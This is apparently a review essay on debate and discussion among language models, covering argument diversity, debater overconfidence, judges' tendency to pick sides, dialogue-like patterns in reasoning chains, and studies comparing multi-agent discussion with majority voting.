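A debate can fail because no debater produces the right argument, and a second model helps with this only if it produces an argument that the first one did not. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the arguments of models from different companies differ. They took 195 debates from the New York Times, each with several short essays by invited writers, and gave the same questions to recent versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Another model extracted the main argument of every essay and judged whether pairs of arguments were substantially the same. Two human annotators each agreed with it on 93% of the pairs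 they checked.

Within a debate, an argument is unique if no other argument in its group is substantially the same. Bigger groups have more chances of a match, so Kim, Chang and colleagues calculated what share would be unique in a random sample of $m$ arguments from a group of $n$:

$$U_m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\binom{n-1-d_i}{m-1}}{\binom{n-1}{m-1}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of other arguments that match argument $i$, and the fraction is the chance that none of them is sampled with it. If two of nine writers make the same argument and five arguments are sampled, each of the two counts as half unique, because when one is in the sample, the other has an even chance of being there too.

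Unique arguments made up 65.3% of the human arguments and 3.4% of the models' arguments. One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models recommended keeping the hygiene that prevents disease and giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar. The others wrote about topics like advertising, religious purification and cultural differences in standards of cleanliness.

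The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between a model and an ordinary person, because the newspaper invited its writers, and editors who arrange a debate have reason to choose people who disagree. Each model also contributed only one representative argument per debate, which hides any variation between its own essays. The comparison is still a reasonable test of what a group gains by adding a model from another company, and on these questions the group gained very little. The gap also appeared in longer essays from the magazine Boston Review, where 78.6% of the human arguments and 18.4% of the models' were unique. Memorised essays can't fully explain the gap, because it remained in a handful of recent forums, most of them too new for at least some of the models to have trained on.

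Models made more varied arguments when asked to. When Kim, Chang and colleagues told each model to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, the share of main arguments that were unique ranged from 45% (GPT) to 82% (Gemini). But each model still made only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. Together, the five models made 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made. They also made many arguments that no human writer had used. The study did not measure whether the arguments were good, so we can't tell from it how often a missing one would have settled the question.

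Models also tended to support the same conclusion with the same reasons. Among essays that shared a main argument, 41.0% of people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of models'. People more often named a particular case, such as the flood damage from Hurricane Sandy, while models wrote that "research indicates" something or recommended a balance between several interests. Such general statements could be a problem for judged debate, because they give an opponent little to refute, whereas an opponent can check what happened in a particular storm. Barnes and Christiano had to invent rules to stop human debaters from gaining an advantage by being vague, and models seem to be vague by default.

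### Overconfidence

A debater who meets a strong objection should become less sure of winning. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested whether models do. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 three-round debates on policy motions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and QwQ-32B. After writing each speech, a model privately stated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

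Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning should average 50%. The models' average estimate was 72.9% at the start, 77.7% after the second speech and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished above 75%.

Prasad and Nguyen call this last result logically impossible, which is slightly too strong. Each model gave its estimate before seeing the opponent's latest speech, so two sensible debaters could occasionally both put their chances of winning above 50%. Over many debates, though, sensible debaters' estimates would still have to average 50%, and the models' estimates were far above that.

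The models' confidence rose even when they had no reason to think they were better than their opponents. Prasad and Nguyen had models debate identical copies of themselves and told them that the opponent was equally capable, and confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they also told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Bluffing does not explain the increase either, because the numbers were nearly the same whether or not the opponent could see them.

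People also overestimate their chances of winning a debate. Prasad and Nguyen compare their results with an earlier study of American college debaters, who put their own chances at 65% on average. The students' estimates varied much more than the models', which suggests that the students paid more attention to the particular debate they were in.

The habit depends partly on instructions. When the prompt asked models to think about why the opponent could win as well as why they themselves would, their confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%. The six AI judges in the study often disagreed about who had won, so it is hard to say which models had good reason to be confident.

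Judged debate can still work when the debaters are overconfident, because the judge decides the outcome. But if both debaters are sure, the judge can learn nothing from how confident they sound. Overconfidence does more direct harm in group discussion, because a model that becomes more confident after hearing a good objection won't correct its answer. However, the debaters in this experiment had fixed sides, and models without fixed sides often do the opposite and yield to a majority.

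### Taking sides

A model's willingness to take a side also depends on its role. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions on which people disagree or which nobody can yet answer, such as whether there are parallel universes. Among questions with recorded human answers, they mostly kept those on which no more than 70% of people had agreed. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, two Llama models and Mistral 7B each answered the questions directly, judged short arguments for the two sides, and took part in debates judged by another model. Neutral answers or ties were always possible.

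The models were fairly neutral when they answered questions directly, but were much more likely to choose a side when they judged debates. For example, a model asked whether it is better to have many friends or a few close ones may answer that it depends on the person, but declare one side the winner when it judges a debate on the same question.

This is less inconsistent than it looks, because a judge compares two texts, and one can be better than the other even if the question has no answer. Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges' scores reflected reasoning and presentation, and were very low for one-word answers, which left little to assess. The neutrality of the direct answers was also fragile, since GPT-4o often picked a side when the researchers didn't offer it a neutral option.

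Someone might mistake the verdict for evidence about the question. If the debaters have no good evidence about parallel universes, the judge should say so. Radharapu and colleagues also found that judges tended to keep their initial view whichever models were debating, so some verdicts may depend little on the debate.

### Persuading without understanding

To attack the right reason, a debater has to see which of the opponent's reasons support which claim. de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, argue that models can persuade people without being able to do this. They collected 38 debates between a person and ChatGPT or GPT-4 Turbo, and 13 between models. GPT-4 Turbo worked with a set of formal debating rules, and in its 28 debates with people, 11% of its opponents, or about three people, said they had changed their minds.

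Five professional annotators then picked out the arguments in the transcripts and recorded whether each one came with reasons, whether the reasons were relevant and whether they made the conclusion more likely. They also gave points for strength and named a winner. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 did the same task. De Wynter and Yuan measured agreement on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.86 on the questions about arguments. GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators was 0.6 at best, and Phi-3.5's was 0 on several questions. All four models often reported that a speaker had given no reasons when the annotators had found some.

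The models also contradicted themselves more often than people did. People chose the side they had given the most points as the winner in 73% of cases. The models did so in 55% of cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in only 35%.

The evidence is too weak to support De Wynter and Yuan's conclusion that the models don't understand what they are asked to evaluate. Agreement of 0.6 is well above chance, two of the models often failed to give their answers in the requested format, and the people's agreement on the winner was only 0.41. More importantly, the models that debated were not the ones that analysed the debates, so the study didn't test whether GPT-4 Turbo understood the arguments it made in the debates.

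### Dialogue inside a single model

If models have absorbed the patterns of human conversation, they might also use them when they reason alone. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding correct answers. These chains often read like a discussion, with questions, objections and changes of plan. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is partly why such models solve more problems.

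They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. For comparison they used DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, ordinary chat models that developers had built from the same pretrained models. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read every chain of thought and counted four patterns:

- asking a question and then answering it
- moving to a different idea or approach
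- objecting to an earlier idea
- reconciling two conflicting ideas

Longer chains have more room for all four patterns, so Kim, Lai and colleagues adjusted for length and compared the models on the same problems. DeepSeek-R1's chains were 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain a question and its answer, 21.3 points more likely to contain a change of approach and 19.1 points more likely to contain a reconciliation. QwQ-32B differed from its chat model by 29 to 46 points on each pattern. DeepSeek-R1 also used the patterns more on harder problems.

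The researchers checked Gemini's labels against those of a human rater, and their counts agreed reasonably well, with scores between 0.63 and 0.86 out of 1. They also gave Gemini transcripts of Intelligence Squared debates without the speakers' names. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69% when there were four.

These checks show that the labels are fairly consistent, but not that a chain of thought contains a conversation. A phrase like "Wait, that can't be right" was labelled as a conflict between perspectives, but people say such things to themselves when they do sums alone. Unlike the debate transcripts, which had several speakers, a chain of thought may have a single speaker who keeps noticing mistakes.

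The next experiment tested whether conversational language affects accuracy. Kim, Lai and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can try to interpret. In a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they chose a feature that activates on words like "Oh!", when a speaker is surprised or has just realised something. Almost two thirds of the text that activated it was conversation. They strengthened this feature while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, one way to reach 32 is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

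Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 of these puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. With the feature strengthened, the model also produced more of all four conversational patterns and checked its results against the target more often.

This is good evidence that the surprise feature affects accuracy, but weaker evidence that conversation does. When the researchers strengthened random conversational features, accuracy was only about 4 points higher than with random features unrelated to conversation. So most of the improvement came from something particular to the surprise feature, which may have just prompted the model to stop and check its work.

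They also looked at how the patterns arise. They took Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model that had gone through pretraining but no post-training, and trained it on Countdown with the reward

$$r = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is correct and $f$ is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and answer in the required format. Nothing in the reward depended on dialogue. Over 250 steps of training, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions with answers became more common, and so did objections. Changes of approach increased until about step 160 and then declined, as the model began to need fewer attempts. Reconciliation hardly increased. At step 40 the model was listing combinations mechanically, but by step 120 it was writing "we", admitting when it had no luck and suggesting other things to try.

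Kim, Lai and colleagues then asked whether teaching dialogue first helps. They trained some copies of the model on correct worked solutions written as a conversation between several characters, and other copies on correct solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. Then they rewarded both groups for accuracy as before.

| Model | Steps of reward training | Accuracy after dialogue | Accuracy after monologue |
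|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | about 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | about 18% |

The problems were the same, so the form of the solutions seems to have made the difference. Copies that had learned dialogue on Countdown also improved faster than untaught ones at telling true political headlines from false ones. But with Qwen, a copy that had seen no worked solutions eventually caught up with the one taught by dialogue, so in that case dialogue sped up learning without raising the final level. Both models are also very small by current standards, and number puzzles reward trying many combinations, which suits a style full of fresh attempts.

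A larger model gave more mixed results. In *DialogueReason*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained QwQ-32B to reason through conversations between invented characters in invented settings, such as a "Quantum Café" for a physics problem. On single problems from a mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 73.1%. With ten problems in one prompt, the dialogue-trained model scored 37.7% and the original model 26.7%. Using new characters and a new setting for each problem seems to have stopped the model from mixing the problems up. But the original model had no extra training in its usual style, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to dialogue.

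If reasoning models already raise and answer objections on their own, a second model that raises the same objections will add little. Debate would then help only if the second model knows or notices something the first does not.

### Where the habits come from

The most direct test of where a habit comes from would be to give the same debates to versions of one model from different stages of training. Some developers publish both the pretrained model and later versions, so researchers could do this. The pretrained model may not follow instructions, but it can continue a transcript. If it already shows the habit, post-training did not create it.

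| Habit | What the evidence points to | Experiment that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Polite replies that express trust | Post-training | Collect forum replies from one model after each stage of training |
| A narrow range of arguments | Post-training, perhaps together with similar pretraining text | Count the distinct arguments in many essays from a pretrained model and from its finished version |
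| Overconfidence in debate | Neither clearly | Have both versions complete a debate transcript that ends with a speaker's estimate of winning |
| Taking sides as a judge | Neither | Change only the role in the prompt, and compare the effect on both versions |
| Persuading without analysing | Neither | Have one model debate and then analyse the same debate, without telling it which side it wrote |
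| Dialogue in reasoning | Post-training strengthens it, and pretraining probably supplies it | Pretrain small models with and without conversations in the text, then reward both for correct answers |

The models probably didn't simply copy their polite tone from online arguments, because people on the forum rarely wrote that way. Dönmez and Falenska suspect it comes from training on human preferences. They point to differences between Mistral 7B, which they class as instruction-tuned, and the two chat models. But these models also differed in their pretraining, and Mistral expressed trust almost routinely too.

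Some evidence suggests that the rewards used in post-training could contribute to models' narrow range of arguments. These rewards often come from reward models, programs that predict which answer people would prefer. Kim, Chang and colleagues tested two reward models on essays by people. One favored essays whose main argument other writers had also used in 74.7% of the debates, and the other did so in 67.0%. When a person and a language model had made the same argument, both reward models always favored the language model's essay. Rewards like these would push a model towards common arguments in the style that models already have. That doesn't prove that this happened to the five models in the study, and common arguments may be common because they are good. Similar pretraining text could also explain why models from different companies make the same argument.

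Models' overconfidence in debate could come from pretraining or post-training. Human debaters are also overconfident, so models could have learned it from their writing. But Prasad and Nguyen cite earlier work in which pretrained models gave fairly accurate probabilities for factual answers, and those probabilities became less accurate after training on human preferences. That work did not test models in debates, though, and all ten models that did debate had been through post-training.

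The evidence is strongest for dialogue in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share their pretraining, so the difference between them must come from later training. The Countdown experiment shows that a reward for correct answers can be enough to bring out the patterns. Since the reward contained no examples of dialogue, the small model must already have had some tendency towards it, most likely from pretraining. A pretraining origin would not prove that the model learned the habit from people, because, as Kim, Chang and colleagues note, the data used to train new models now includes text written by other models.

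## Does discussion among models beat a simple vote?

A group of models usually answers more accurately than one model that answers once. This would often be true even if the members never read each other's answers, because a majority vote cancels some of their mistakes. A fair test of discussion therefore compares it with a vote.

### The first results

The case for discussion began with experiments that Du and colleagues published in 2023. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, on six tasks. They compared discussion among three copies with a single answer and with a copy that reviewed its own answer. On three of the tasks, they also compared discussion with a majority vote.

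| Task (score) | One answer | One copy reviewing itself | Majority vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (%) | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School mathematics (%) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Choosing a chess move (a chess program's rating) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Facts in biographies (%) | 66.0 | 68.3 | Not tested | 73.8 |
| MMLU, a broad exam (%) | 63.9 | 57.7 | Not tested | 71.1 |
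| Naming a legal chess move (%) | 29.3 | 38.8 | Not tested | 45.2 |

Discussion scored highest on all six tasks. Its lead over the vote was large in arithmetic, but in school mathematics it was only four questions out of 100, which could easily be chance. Du and colleagues left the vote out of the last three tasks because the answers were hard to compare. That makes sense for biographies, but MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, so they could have counted votes there. Three copies that discuss a question also write twice as many answers as three copies that only vote.

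Some of the gain may have come from how a program read the answers. The program has to find the final answer in a paragraph written by the model, and if it looks in the wrong place, it marks a correct answer wrong. Choi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the same kind of school mathematics. With the 2023 method of finding answers, discussion scored 75.3% and a vote 67.0%. When they told every copy of the model to put its final answer in a fixed format, discussion scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. This shows that a detail of marking can reverse the result, but it doesn't prove that the 2023 gains were an error, since the model was different.

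### What a vote gains without discussion

Suppose five agents answer a question with two possible answers, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4 + 0.6^5 \approx 0.683$$

So the group is right about 68% of the time without any discussion, and a group of nine would be right about 73% of the time. An experimenter who compared a five-agent discussion with a single agent could mistakenly credit the discussion with an eight-point gain that voting alone would produce.

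Voting helps even more when a question has many possible wrong answers, because the mistaken votes are split among them. In arithmetic, one copy of Qwen2.5-7B was right 81% of the time. The formula above gives about 95% for a group of five, but a vote among five copies was right 99% of the time.

But voting only helps on questions where the right answer is the most likely one. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, so that it still averages 60%. With two possible answers, a vote among five copies is right 99% of the time on the first half and 16% on the second, so the average falls to 58%. Voting strengthens whatever answer the model already tends to give, so discussion would have an advantage if it could correct answers that most copies get wrong.

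### Why counting answers is not enough

Choi and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions discussion does not make an agent more accurate on average. In their model, an agent keeps a count for each possible answer, say 3 for Rome and 2 for New York. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total, and this is also the chance that the agent will give it. When the agent reads the others' answers, it adds 1 to an answer's count for each agent who gave it. If answer 1 is correct, agent $i$'s belief in it after round $t$ is

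$$p_{i,t} = \frac{\alpha_{i,t-1}^{(1)} + c_{i,t}^{(1)}}{\sum_{k}\left(\alpha_{i,t-1}^{(k)} + c_{i,t}^{(k)}\right)}$$

where $\alpha^{(k)}$ is the agent's old count for answer $k$ and $c^{(k)}$ is the number of agents it has just seen give that answer.

Take the agent with 3 for Rome and 2 for New York, whose belief in Rome is 0.6, and let it read one peer who is right 60% of the time. If the peer answers Rome, the counts become 4 and 2, and the belief rises to 0.667. If the peer answers New York, they become 3 and 3, and it falls to 0.5. On average, the new belief is

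$$0.6 \times 0.667 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

which is where the agent started. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale: it may go up or down, but its expected next value is always its present one. A gambler's money in a fair game behaves the same way.

The theorem needs the agents that $i$ reads to have the same average belief in the right answer as $i$ itself:

$$\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} p_{j,t-1} = p_{i,t-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[p_{i,t}] = p_{i,t-1}$$

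Here $N(i)$ is the set of agents whose answers $i$ reads, and the expected value takes everyone's beliefs after round $t-1$ as given. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition. If the peer in the example were right 80% of the time, the agent's belief would rise to 0.633 on average. But the stronger peer's belief would fall by the same amount on average from reading the weaker agent's answers, if both had the same total count.

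The result is about each agent's belief, and the group's vote can get worse even when those beliefs stay the same on average. Suppose five agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, and each then adds all five agents' answers, including its own, to its counts. A vote before the discussion is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but because they have all added the same answers, they tend to be wrong together, and a second vote is right only 66.7% of the time.

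### Seven tests of discussion against voting

Choi and colleagues compared discussion with a simple vote on seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, completing a passage, common sense, and which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Each group had five copies of a model. In one form of discussion, every copy read all the others' answers; in another, each read only some of them; and in a third, a central copy combined the answers. The discussions lasted two, three or five rounds.

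| Model | One copy | Best form of discussion | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Voting beat discussion with both models, even though the comparison favoured discussion by using the best of its nine versions, chosen after the fact. With Qwen, the whole difference comes from the arithmetic test, where discussion lowered accuracy. Without that test, discussion averages 73.4% and voting 73.2% with Qwen, while voting stays about two points ahead with Llama.

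Results were similar with stronger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best discussion scored within half a point of each other on the two tests used. With three copies of GPT-4, they scored within a point of each other on all four tests.

The researchers also checked whether the average copy's accuracy stayed level from round to round, as the theorem predicts. On the medical questions, Qwen's accuracy stayed at about 80% through five rounds, but in formal logic it fell from 49% after the first round to 40% after the fifth. In arithmetic, a copy working alone was right 81% of the time, while the average copy was right 54% of the time after one round of discussion. The theorem therefore fits some of these tests but can't explain why discussion lowered accuracy so much in others.

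### What would make discussion help

In the theorem, an agent counts answers and ignores the reasons for them. Discussion helps only if right answers carry more weight than wrong ones. Suppose the agent from the earlier example finds the case for Rome convincing, so it adds 2 to its count when a peer answers Rome but only 1 when a peer answers New York. Its average belief in Rome then rises from 0.6 to about 0.63 in one step. Students who solve the card problem together presumably do something like this, since they can see why the 7 matters and don't treat it as one vote among five.

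Choi and colleagues tried three ways of biasing the updates towards correct answers. In the first, a copy that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the discussion. With Qwen, this raised average accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 83%. But applying the rule requires knowing the right answer, so the result only shows how much a group could gain if its members never abandoned a correct answer.

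The other two rules use the majority's answer as a stand-in for the truth. Under one, a copy keeps its answer if it agreed with the majority in the previous round. Under the other, it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised the average for two rounds of full discussion from about 73% to 76%, mostly by making discussion more like a vote. That is still slightly below the 76.9% that a vote reaches with no discussion.

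Later papers look for more practical ways around the theorem. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected belief in the right answer rises if agents state how confident they are, weight answers by that confidence, and tend to be more confident when they are right. That last condition is demanding, given how sure of winning both sides were in Prasad and Nguyen's debates. The paper also recommends starting with more varied answers, which makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right one. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) instead trains models for discussion, and proves that belief in the right answer will rise if the training makes an agent's private assessment of the discussion favour the truth. The proof assumes that training has this effect, so experiments have to test it.

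According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Hu and colleagues proved in 2025 that interaction can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. One is that at least one agent starts with an answer that fits the truth well, which the group can then build on. This is compatible with the martingale result, though the two seem to conflict, because they assume different things about how agents react to a good answer. A good answer spreads if agents recognise it, but has no more influence than a bad one if they only count it as a vote.

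### Voting and consensus as ways to end a discussion

A group that discusses a question still has to settle on an answer. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven rules for doing this, using three copies of Llama 3 8B with different expert roles. Under the three consensus rules, the copies talk until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agree. Under the four voting rules, they talk for three rounds and then vote on the proposed solutions, for example by ranking them or dividing points among them.

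Voting scored 13.2 points higher than consensus on average on three sets of reasoning questions, while consensus scored 2.8 points higher on three sets of knowledge questions. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore recommend voting for reasoning and consensus for knowledge. They suggest that voting preserves several lines of reasoning, while consensus makes the copies check one another's facts.

The advice about reasoning depends heavily on two of the three tests:

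| Reasoning test | Voting, 8B model | Consensus, 8B model | Voting, 70B model | Consensus, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| Questions with hidden steps (StrategyQA) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |

The gap on the murder mysteries vanished with the larger model. The researchers explain that the small model often failed to follow the instructions on that test when it worked alone or under consensus. The gap in reading comprehension remained, but consensus did better on the questions that have no answer in the text. The copies also talked for longer under voting (3.4 rounds on average) than under consensus (1.4), so the comparison isn't purely between ways of deciding.

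Approval voting lets each copy of the model support as many solutions as it likes. On MMLU, 59% of the discussions that used this rule ended without a decision, because the copies approved of nearly every solution and the solutions tied.

None of these results shows that discussion helped, because every vote came after one. With the 70B model, a single copy that reasoned step by step scored 66.8% on the murder mysteries, higher than any group method. Other experiments in the study suggest that less contact between copies is better. On StrategyQA, accuracy rose slightly with more copies and fell slightly with more rounds. When every copy had to write its own solution before reading the others, accuracy rose by 3.3 points. It rose by 7.4 points when the copies also stopped exchanging messages and saw only one another's solutions from the previous round.

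### A larger benchmark and its failures

Results for discussion are hard to compare because researchers use different models, questions and instructions. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared three published discussion methods with a majority vote among five answers. It ran the methods under the same conditions on nine models, including Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini, using 13 sets of questions, seven in text and six with images.

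On text questions, the standard method from 2023 beat the vote by 0.5 to 1.3 points with four of the five models and trailed it by 0.2 points with the other. But its three copies of the model each write at least two answers, while the vote's five copies each write one, so it produces more text and involves much more reading. A method that forces one copy to object to the other did worse than the vote with every model, by 2.4 to 14.4 points, so telling a model to disagree apparently doesn't help it find real mistakes.

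On image questions, the standard method beat the vote with all five models, by 3.8 points on average. This looks like the benchmark's best evidence for discussion, but the vote may have been a weak baseline. The model reasoned step by step before giving each of the vote's five answers, and such reasoning lowered these models' accuracy on images. GPT-4o-mini got 39.6% of questions about pathology images right when it answered directly and 14.4% when it reasoned first. With four of the five models, a single direct answer beat the vote across the image tests. Li and colleagues did not report a vote among direct answers, which would have been a fairer comparison.

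They also sorted 100 failed discussions by hand. In 65% of them, the copies had reinforced one another's errors. In another 17%, a copy gave the right answer but the final selection did not pick it. In the rest, a copy gave up a right answer to agree with the others, or the discussion became repetitive or lost its format.

Discussion isn't necessarily to blame for all of the 65%, because a vote would also have failed if every copy began with the same wrong belief. These cases show that discussion often doesn't correct shared errors, but a sample of failures can't show how often discussion creates them.

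Given the 17%, a different remedy may be to choose better among the answers a group already has. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) measured the potential gain using 1,754 discussions among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The majority was right in 74.3% of them, and a minority was right in another 10%. A perfect selector would therefore reach 84.3%, but building one would require a way to tell when to overrule the majority, which is most of the original problem.

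### Comparisons at equal cost

The most direct test gives discussion and voting the same resources, as Ferreira and colleagues did with their nine-answer vote. Their models included recent reasoning models such as Qwen3.5-27B, and the near tie on average also holds on most of the separate tests:

| Test | One answer | Discussion | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
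| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Only the vote's lead in common sense was large enough to rule out chance. The researchers also had the models write biographies of computer scientists, a task on which Du and colleagues had not tested a vote. Other models checked the claims against reference articles. After discussion, 55.6% of the checkable claims were right, one percentage point more than in a single biography. When nine separate biographies were pooled instead, 64.6% were right.

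Yet discussion in this study corrected more answers than it spoiled. Copies changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. This gain doesn't fit the idea that beliefs stay level on average, but it can happen without any good arguments. If five agents who are each right 60% of the time all adopt the majority's answer, each becomes right 68% of the time, but the group does no better than an initial vote would have done.

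Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that had made discussion look worse than it was. A model can only process a limited amount of text at once, and long discussions between reasoning models sometimes reached that limit before the models could answer. The program then marked the empty reply wrong. In one comparison, discussion trailed voting by 1.8 points before the researchers raised the limit, and by less than 0.1 afterwards.

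Other tests from 2026 also mostly found that discussion has little or no advantage over voting. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) let both methods write the same number of tokens and concluded that voting does at least as well. This comparison favors discussion because it doesn't count the tokens the copies read. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found discussion slightly ahead on average at equal computation, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

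It is less clear whether discussion beats one model that thinks for longer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3-30B, a 70B model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on questions that require combining several facts. When two debaters shared a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, they scored an average of 3.0 points lower than a single model with the same limit. At 10,000 tokens, the difference was 0.6 points. The larger deficits in the *PACE* reanalysis match the average of the deficits for debate and for another method, in which models work on a question one step at a time.

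Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to prefer a single model. If $Y$ is the right answer, $C$ everything one model has in view, and $M$ the messages that a group makes from it, then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Passing messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. So one model that makes perfect use of what it has in view will do at least as well as a group. But models often fail because they reason badly from information they already have, and the inequality does not rule out that a second attempt or an objection would help with that.

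Unlike Tran and Kiela, *Think More or Read More?* found that discussion beat a single model, which had room for about 8,000 tokens. The two studies used different questions and counted tokens differently, so both results may hold for the cases they tested. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that, on a hard version of MMLU, copies of the same model that revised their answers alone matched or beat copies that discussed their answers. The worst result for discussion came from a small model, Ministral-3-8B, on difficult arithmetic problems. It scored 24.7% with one answer, 48.3% when copies corrected themselves separately, and 20.7% when they read one another's work. Reading one another's work also took more than twice as much compute as separate correction.

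The strongest model in these equal-cost tests was probably Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. Stronger models might be better at recognising a good argument, which would help discussion, but they also make fewer mistakes for discussion to correct.

### Where discussion does better

A vote can only return an answer that a model has already given, but discussion can produce a new one. Du and colleagues give an example with ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. When the download is 40% done, her computer restarts for 20 minutes, and she has to download the file again from the beginning. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes because it didn't account for her starting over, and Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's reply, ChatGPT added the 40 minutes before the restart, the 20 minutes of the restart and the 100 minutes of a full download, and got the correct total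 of 160.

Discussion would have a clear lead only if such cases were common, and on most tests they don't seem to be. One exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that require a chain of four facts. With a limit of 5,000 thinking tokens, debate scored 47.0%, compared with 43.4% for a group whose separate answers went to a judge and 41.9% for a single model. But Gemini tended not to use the full allowance. When Tran and Kiela asked the single model to analyse the question before answering, it reached 45.5%, so most of debate's advantage over the single model may have come from more thinking.

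Groups may also help when the input is corrupted. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in a text with random ones, a group of models working in sequence beat a single model. They did not test debate this way, but models that check one another's reading might have a similar advantage.

Discussion may also help with open-ended work, since a group can't count votes on a story. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the martingale theorem assumes a fixed list of answers, so it doesn't apply to creative tasks, where quality could rise from round to round. This makes improvement possible but doesn't show that it happens. When Choi and colleagues had models discuss summaries of 30 news articles, the summaries' overlap with human-written ones hardly changed.

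If discussion helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could vote on most of them and discuss only those where it would help. But it is hard to tell in advance which those are. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* tried to do so from the results of a vote among three answers. Its method identified questions on which discussion would do no harm, but not the ones on which it would help.

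## Why do models abandon correct answers in discussion?

When discussion makes a group less accurate, it is usually because agents abandoned correct answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) studied this in all ten possible groups of three made from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with repeats allowed. GPT-4o-mini is the strongest model and Mistral 7B the weakest. Each group voted on common-sense questions, MMLU exam questions and school mathematics problems, discussed them for two rounds and voted again. The table gives accuracy before and after discussion for five of the groups.

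| Group | Common sense | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
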